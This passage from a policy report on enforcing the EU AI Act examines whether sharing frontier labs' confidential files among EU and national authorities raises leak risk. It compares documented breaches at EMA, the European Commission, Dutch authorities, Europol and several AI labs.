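The CRA Single Reporting Platform opened on 11 September 2026. Six days earlier, it still had no published web address, according to ComplexDiscovery, which also noted that fines for breaking the rules apply, on the face of the text, only from December 2027. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that users log in with multifactor authentication, but representatives can submit up to 20 reports before their link to the manufacturer is confirmed.

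ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, describes security tests carried out before the launch and further tests to follow when necessary. The early problems it lists mostly concern convenience. Companies have to type each report into an English-language form, and a faulty counter can show a report as overdue before its 72 hours are up. The page does not give the number of reports, so it is hard to tell how much sensitive material the platform already holds. After a wave of cyberattacks at the beginning of November, EU bodies reminded manufacturers to use the platform, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). It isn't known whether earlier reports through the platform helped anyone respond to those attacks. Two months is too short to show whether the experts or the lawmakers were right about the danger of theft.

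There is less reason to share a description of an AI lab's security widely than to share a software flaw, and the AI Act seldom requires it. The Commission justifies sharing reports of software flaws on the grounds that each CSIRT can use them to protect its own country, for example by warning a hospital that uses the affected product. The experts doubted that agencies could do much with flaws that had no fix, but a benefit is at least plausible in every country. A national AI authority can do much less with a description of how a lab in California guards its weights.

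### The case for spreading oversight

The simplest argument for having many authorities is that no single break-in can then expose every file. Suppose 27 authorities each hold a different company's file, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a year. There is a 42% chance that at least one file leaks, but almost no chance that all 27 do. If one central authority with the same 2% risk holds every file, the chance of a leak falls to 2%, but a single break-in could expose all 27. The expected number of stolen files is 0.54 a year in both cases.

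Whether it is better for one authority or several to hold the files depends on the files. Losing the security plans of ten labs at once could be far worse than losing them one at a time, because the thief could compare them and attack the weakest lab. Having several holders reduces this risk only if they divide the files between them. If every authority has a copy of every file, a thief can steal the whole collection from any of them.

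For frontier models, the AI Office itself receives all the labs' answers, so the most serious danger may be a single large break-in in Brussels. The Office could get some of the benefit of dividing the files among several holders by keeping each lab's documents apart, with different passwords and staff.

Authorities can also correct each other's mistakes. Finding a fault is a best-shot problem, because one good examiner is enough. If each of three authorities independently has a 30% chance of noticing that a lab's safety test was too easy, the chance that at least one notices is about 66%. Each additional reader raises this chance, just as it raises the chance of a leak. A second authority is also useful if the first is reluctant to act against a powerful company.

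Additional readers can also make each other less careful. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that a system with more backup can be less reliable if people leave the work to others. If each of the three authorities assumed that the other two were checking, and its own chance of noticing the fault fell to 10%, the three together would have a 27% chance of finding it, which is lower than the chance for one diligent authority. The AI Office would do better to ask one authority or a small group of experts to review its conclusion than to send the file to everybody.

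National authorities are also closer to the people an AI system may harm. A Finnish authority is more likely than an official in Brussels to hear that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Finnish, or that a recruitment tool rejects graduates of certain local schools. It can collect complaints, speak to the people affected and test the product as they use it, all without access to the lab's secrets. The most useful information for detecting local harm goes from the member states to Brussels, and the AI Office can act on it without sending them a copy of the lab's file.

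## The security record of EU bodies, national authorities and AI labs

EU bodies, national authorities and AI labs have all lost information in recent years. Their cases show what kind of material got out, how long the holders took to notice, and whom they told. However, no published figures can replace the invented leak risks used so far in this report.

### Company files at the European Medicines Agency

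The closest precedent for a regulator losing a frontier lab's documents is the theft of vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines before they go on sale in the EU. In late 2020 the agency was examining the first COVID-19 vaccines and held "troves of confidential COVID-19 data", according to The Independent's *EU regulator*.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a cyberattack on 9 December 2020. In a joint statement quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*, Pfizer and BioNTech said that intruders had opened documents from their vaccine application on an EMA server, but that nobody had breached the companies' own systems. The intruders also reached documents that Moderna had sent the agency before applying for approval, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

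The agency learned the extent of the theft in stages. EMA first reported that the intruders had opened a limited number of documents belonging to other parties. It later found that the breach was confined to one IT application and that the intruders had mainly looked for COVID-19 material. On 12 January 2021 it confirmed that some of the documents were on the internet, as The Star's *Cyberattackers leaked Covid-19 vaccine data after EU hack* (2021) reported the next day. NetSec.news dates the first postings to 31 December 2020. On 15 January, EMA added that the hackers had "manipulated" stolen documents before publishing them.

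It is less clear how long the intruders had access. They took emails and documents from November, but that doesn't show when they got in. In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Russian hackers had had access for more than a month, but it relied on anonymous sources.

The theft did not delay the approval of any vaccine. But the intruders took documents from the regulator that, as far as the companies knew, nobody had managed to steal from them directly. Critics of the AI Act's enforcement fear this kind of leak, and here it required breaching only one authority. The intruders reached only one application, and the damage might have been worse if they had reached more.

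The usual arguments about confidentiality overlook the problem of manipulated documents. If somebody published an altered version of a lab's risk assessment, the lab and the AI Office could deny that it was genuine, but they could not easily prove that it had been altered without releasing the confidential original.

### Two breaches at the Commission

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, disclosed two breaches in the first three months of 2026. The first affected the system that manages its staff's mobile phones. Help Net Security's *European Commission hit by cyberattackers targeting mobile management platform* (2026) reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, detected the intrusion on 30 January. According to the Commission's statement, reprinted by CDE Almería, the intruders may have obtained the names and mobile numbers of some staff. The Commission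 cleaned the system within nine hours and found no sign that anyone had broken into the phones.

A list of names and numbers is much less valuable than a lab's security plan, but it could help attackers target the people who can open such a plan, as could the published list of scientific panel members.

The second breach was larger. It hit an Amazon cloud account that supports public websites on europa.eu, the EU's web domain. CERT-EU (2026) published an unusually full account, from which the order of events is clear:

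| Date in March 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 | The intruder obtained a key to the account |
| 24 | The Commission's security team received the first alerts |
| 25 | The Commission informed CERT-EU and secured the key |
| 27 | The Commission disclosed the breach to the public |
| 28 | ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money over stolen data, published the files |
| 31 | The Commission began meetings with the affected users of its hosting service |

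The intruder therefore had five days before anyone noticed. The stolen data came to about 91.7 gigabytes compressed and related to the websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service. Of these, 42 were clients within the Commission and at least 29 were separate EU bodies.

ShinyHunters claimed to have confidential documents, contracts and copies of mail servers. When CERT-EU published its account, it had confirmed only names, usernames and email addresses, along with at least 51,992 files related to outgoing emails. Most of those files were automatic notifications with little or no content, but some might contain messages that members of the public had written. CERT-EU was still analysing the databases behind the websites, so its account does not rule out a more serious breach.

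Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the attack had not affected internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). That distinction matters for the labs, because the Commission is unlikely to keep their documents on a public website. Still, Help Net Security's *Second data breach at European Commission this year leaves open questions* (2026) treats the two incidents together as a question about the Commission's resilience. This is fair, because both were in systems that the Commission was responsible for, even though it bought parts of them from suppliers.

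The Commission reported the breach to CERT-EU a day after the first alerts, as EU law requires. It also notified the data-protection officers of the bodies whose data it had lost, on a date that CERT-EU does not give, but meetings with those bodies did not begin until three days after the files went online. If the files had included an AI lab's security plan, three days would have been a long time for the lab not to know that the plan was exposed.

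The intruder got in through a tampered version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, which the Commission had unknowingly installed in a normal update. After the theft, the Commission disabled the stolen keys, and CERT-EU advised all organisations to check such tools more carefully and limit what the tools can access.

### One flaw in several countries

On 29 January 2026, the software company Ivanti warned the Dutch national cybersecurity centre about flaws in its own product for managing mobile devices. CERT-EU detected the intrusion into the Commission's phone system the next day. The Commission did not name the product it used, but Help Net Security reports wide speculation that it was Ivanti's.

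Attackers had already used the flaws against the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Two Dutch ministers told parliament on 6 February that unauthorised people had seen AP employees' names, work email addresses and phone numbers (Rutte and van Marum, 2026, *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Justitie en Veiligheid en van Binnenlandse Zaken*). The Council for the Judiciary, which manages the Dutch courts, was also affected and reported its breach to the AP, as the law requires. The AP reported its own breach to its internal data-protection officer.

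The AP is likely to be an important authority under the AI Act. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026) sets out the cabinet's plan to designate ten market surveillance authorities. The AP would supervise nearly all the banned practices, the transparency rules and most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including recruitment. If it investigated a recruitment tool built on a frontier lab's model, it would be the authority asking the AI Office for information about that model. The plan was in public consultation in April 2026, and the AP will have the Act's powers only once the implementing law is in force.

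Nothing in the ministers' letter suggests that the intruders reached the AP's case files, but the AP's resources are still a concern. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Privacywaakhond krijgt €3 miljoen minder, terwijl datalekken als nooit tevoren toenemen* (2026), the government plans to cut the AP's budget from €59.99 million in 2026 to €56.83 million in 2027 and €48.9 million in 2031. The AP says it needs at least €100 million a year. Those figures cover its existing work. The cabinet has said that the new supervisors may need extra money for the AI Act, and without it the AP would have to protect more sensitive files on a smaller budget.

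Three weeks after the first letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) gave a longer list of public bodies where investigators had found signs of misuse or could not rule it out. The list includes the prison service, the agency that returns migrants, and the Medicines Evaluation Board, which, like EMA, handles companies' confidential files. At the prison service, the intruders saw location data as well as contact details. NL Times' *Major data breach hits Custodial Institutions Agency, staff details exposed* cites a report by the investigative radio programme Argos that the intruders had been inside the service's internal network. Such access would be more serious than the loss of a staff list.

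A similar breach at Valtori, Finland's state IT provider, may have affected up to 50,000 government employees, according to OffSeq's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Ivanti Zero-Day Exploit Exposed Employee Contact Data*, a post on a site that tracks cyber threats. Investigators found that when Valtori removed data, the software only marked it as deleted. An authority could likewise believe it had deleted a lab's document, as the AI Act requires, while a thief could still find the file.

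These bodies each ran the same product, though they did not share a database, and one set of flaws exposed several of them at about the same time. In the earlier calculation, this kind of common failure made a leak less likely. But it also means that a government has to investigate many bodies at once and, as in the Dutch case, may still not know after four weeks which ones lost data.

Attackers can also exploit an authority without stealing anything it holds. In 2026 somebody used a public body's email address to send fraudulent information requests to the online bank Revolut, Welingelichte Kringen reports. This exposed data on 680 customers, including copies of identity documents. A lab could be deceived in the same way by a plausible demand from an authority it had never dealt with. It should check such a demand through a contact it already knows. The Commission receives formal documents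 through its own platform, which makes a false return address easier to spot.

### Europol's expert platform

The Europol Platform for Experts is a website where police specialists from many countries share good practice and other knowledge. In May 2024 a hacker known as IntelBroker offered data from the platform for sale and marked it as sold the same day, according to Dark Reading's *IntelBroker Nabs Europol Info; Agency Investigating* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Claims Major Europol Data Breach* (2024) also reports that the hacker claimed to have classified documents, source code and information about employees.

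Europol confirmed an incident but described it as much smaller, saying that the breach concerned one closed group of users and that the platform held no operational information, according to Cyber Daily. A sample of the data named people from the Slovenian and Austrian police and from Swiss law enforcement. In July the same hacker posted documents about cryptocurrencies that he said came from the platform, according to Cyber Daily's *IntelBroker lists alleged Europol crypto data online* (2024). It is unclear whether they came from a second theft or from the first. Europol said it had taken initial action but did not say how long the intruder had had access.

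This is the case that most resembles a shared workspace for AI authorities. The loss was limited because the platform was separate from Europol's core systems, and the AI Office could copy that separation. The risk is that users put confidential files on a platform meant for general discussion because it is convenient. For example, an official working with colleagues from other countries on a recruitment tool might upload two pages about a lab's access controls to the group's shared folder, where the whole group could open them.

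### What auditors have found

Audits can find security weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed the whole network of EU institutions and agencies in *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022), partly by surveying 65 bodies. It concluded that the network's preparedness was "overall not commensurate with the threats" and that some bodies were far behind others. Around 60% had no chief information security officer, according to a blog post by Ewert in *EU Cybersecurity*.

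Agence Europe reports that significant incidents increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. The auditors used the EMA theft as an example, according to Industrial Cyber's *Sharp rise in cyberattacks on EUIBAs*.

The European Court of Auditors was especially worried about the links between EU bodies, because a weakness in one could expose others (*EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness*, 2022). Agence Europe adds that the links extend to public and private organisations in the member states. The Commission's cloud breach four years later fits the auditors' description well, since a single account held data from dozens of websites.

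The auditors recommended binding security rules and more resources for CERT-EU. The member states responded formally within three months in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Special Report of the European Court of Auditors* (2022), and the regulation on the institutions' cybersecurity followed at the end of 2023. The audit predates those rules, so it is weak evidence about the AI Office in 2026. It provides no evidence about national authorities, which it did not examine.

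A later audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor covered the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards across Europe use to check alerts about wanted people and stolen objects. The audit was confidential, but Bloomberg and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published findings from it in July 2025. The Supervisor had found thousands of weaknesses that it rated as highly severe, and an "excessive number" of accounts with administrator-level access to the database. The contractor, Sopra Steria, took between eight months and more than five and a half years to fix some flaws, although its contract allowed about two months for the serious ones. The reporters found no evidence that anyone had stolen data. The agency that runs the system, eu-LISA, said that it continuously assesses and tests its systems for risks.

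A different organisation runs ICSMS, the product-safety database that national authorities may have to use for AI Act requests, so it may not have the same flaws. But in both cases, national officials use a central system whose weaknesses they cannot repair themselves. If the AI Office put a lab's document into such a system, the document's safety would depend partly on how quickly a contractor installs updates.

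Governments are frequent targets of cyberattacks, but most of the recorded attacks could not expose documents. ENISA counted 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, and public administration was the target of about 38% of those for which it could identify a sector. Across all sectors, 77% of the incidents were attempts to overload a website with traffic, which can make a ministry's page unavailable for an hour but does not reveal the ministry's files.

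A separate ENISA study of public administration found 586 publicly reported incidents in 2024. About 60% were denial-of-service attacks and about 17% were data breaches. That is roughly 100 breaches across all levels of government in the EU, from ministries to town halls. Dividing this number by the 27 member states would not give the risk for an AI authority, because the count covers thousands of bodies that will never see a lab's documents and omits breaches that were not publicly reported.

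### Leaks and thefts at the labs

The labs' security record is no better, and some of the material they lost was more valuable than anything EU bodies are known to have lost since the EMA theft. The labs' incidents include mistakes by staff, breaches at suppliers, and at least one theft by an employee.

xAI lost control of access to its own models. One of its employees accidentally published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the key opened at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. An outsider found the problem, and the lab needed two months and a second warning to fix it.

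In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal files twice within a week in March 2026. *Fortune* found a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model among close to 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store. A few days later, Anthropic released an update to its programming tool Claude Code that included about half a million lines of the tool's source code. The company blamed human error in both cases and said the second had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Neither mistake revealed a model's weights. The source code was for a product built around the model, but competitors could still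 learn from it how Anthropic gets its model to program well.

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. It said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. The users did not need to steal the model's weights, and Anthropic's own defences did not help once an outside organisation had a working connection. This is probably the most useful of the labs' cases for judging the AI Act, since the AI Office may also ask for access to models that the public cannot use.

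Suppliers have caused other losses. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how developers used one of OpenAI's websites. OpenAI said the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

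Researchers linked the hackers behind the supply-chain attack that reached the Commission in March 2026 to a tampered version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training data for several leading labs, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to *Wired*. Related attacks thus hit a regulator and a supplier to the labs in the same month, so their risks were not independent either.

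The clearest theft by an insider was at Google. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a private account. Google discovered the copying about 19 months later, in December 2023. Google had far more money and security staff than any AI authority is likely to have, but the engineer had a legitimate reason to open many of the files.

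Some rivals may not need leaked documents. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. If the accusation is right, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through the product the lab sells, and a leaked description of the training method would add less to what it already has.

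Two older leaks involved model weights. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Both leaks came from people who had received copies, not from break-ins at the labs. These cases support the argument for testing models remotely more directly than any breach at a public authority does.

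### How far the records can be compared

Counting the cases would not show whether labs or authorities are safer. There are hundreds of public authorities and only a few frontier labs, so authorities would have more reported breaches in total even if they were careful. The two groups also store different things. The intruders who breached the Dutch authorities took mostly contact details because they had broken into a system for managing phones, so the breach is little evidence of how well those authorities protect their case files.

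Disclosure differs too. An EU body has to report a significant incident to CERT-EU, and the Dutch ministers informed parliament about theirs, but these duties don't guarantee a public account. CERT-EU published its report on the cloud breach "in the interest of transparency" and with the Commission's agreement, and it may have handled other incidents it has never described.

A lab has more freedom to keep a theft secret when it involves no personal data. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the breach only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. Signatories of the Code of Practice now report serious breaches to the AI Office, so the Office may come to know the labs' security record better than any other outsider.

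The time that each holder took to discover a loss is somewhat easier to compare, although only a few cases have firm dates.

| Case | Delay | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, website hosting | 5 days from the intruder's entry to the first alerts | The Commission |
| OpenAI, data at Mixpanel | 16 days from the supplier's discovery until OpenAI received the affected data | The supplier |
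| xAI, published key | About two months from the first warning until xAI's security team acted | An outside company |
| Google, copied files | About 19 months from the first copying to its discovery | Google |

On these figures the Commission did better than three of the richest companies in the industry, but the comparison is skewed in its favour because an intruder who moves a large amount of data in a few days is easier to detect than an employee who copies files he is allowed to read. The table also omits EMA, for which there is no official date of entry, and any undiscovered thefts. Thefts by the most skilful thieves, including foreign intelligence services, are the most likely to be missing.

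The record is more useful for testing general claims. Labs have lost source code, access to unreleased models and thousands of pages of technical documents without any regulator's involvement, so a lab cannot plausibly argue that its information is safe until a regulator receives it. Nor can the Commission answer a lab's worries just by pointing to its own legal duties, since EMA had a duty to keep company files confidential and was still breached. Some authorities are probably less secure than the labs, but this is unproven, because no public source compares how an AI authority and a lab withstood the same attack, or even assesses them by the same standard.

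Suppliers and contractors were involved in security incidents at both public bodies (the Commission's cloud breach and the Dutch authorities) and AI labs (OpenAI and Anthropic). Before sending a document, the AI Office would therefore learn more about the security risk by asking who runs the recipient's systems than by asking whether the recipient is a public body.

None of the published accounts of these breaches mentions information obtained under the AI Act. This is weak reassurance, because the breaches at EMA, Europol, the Commission and in the Netherlands all happened before the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. The Office was already receiving information from labs through informal talks by March, but the data stolen from the Commission came from public websites, and nothing in CERT-EU's account connects it to the Office's files. If a leak has happened since,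 the authority responsible would not necessarily have had to tell the lab or the public.
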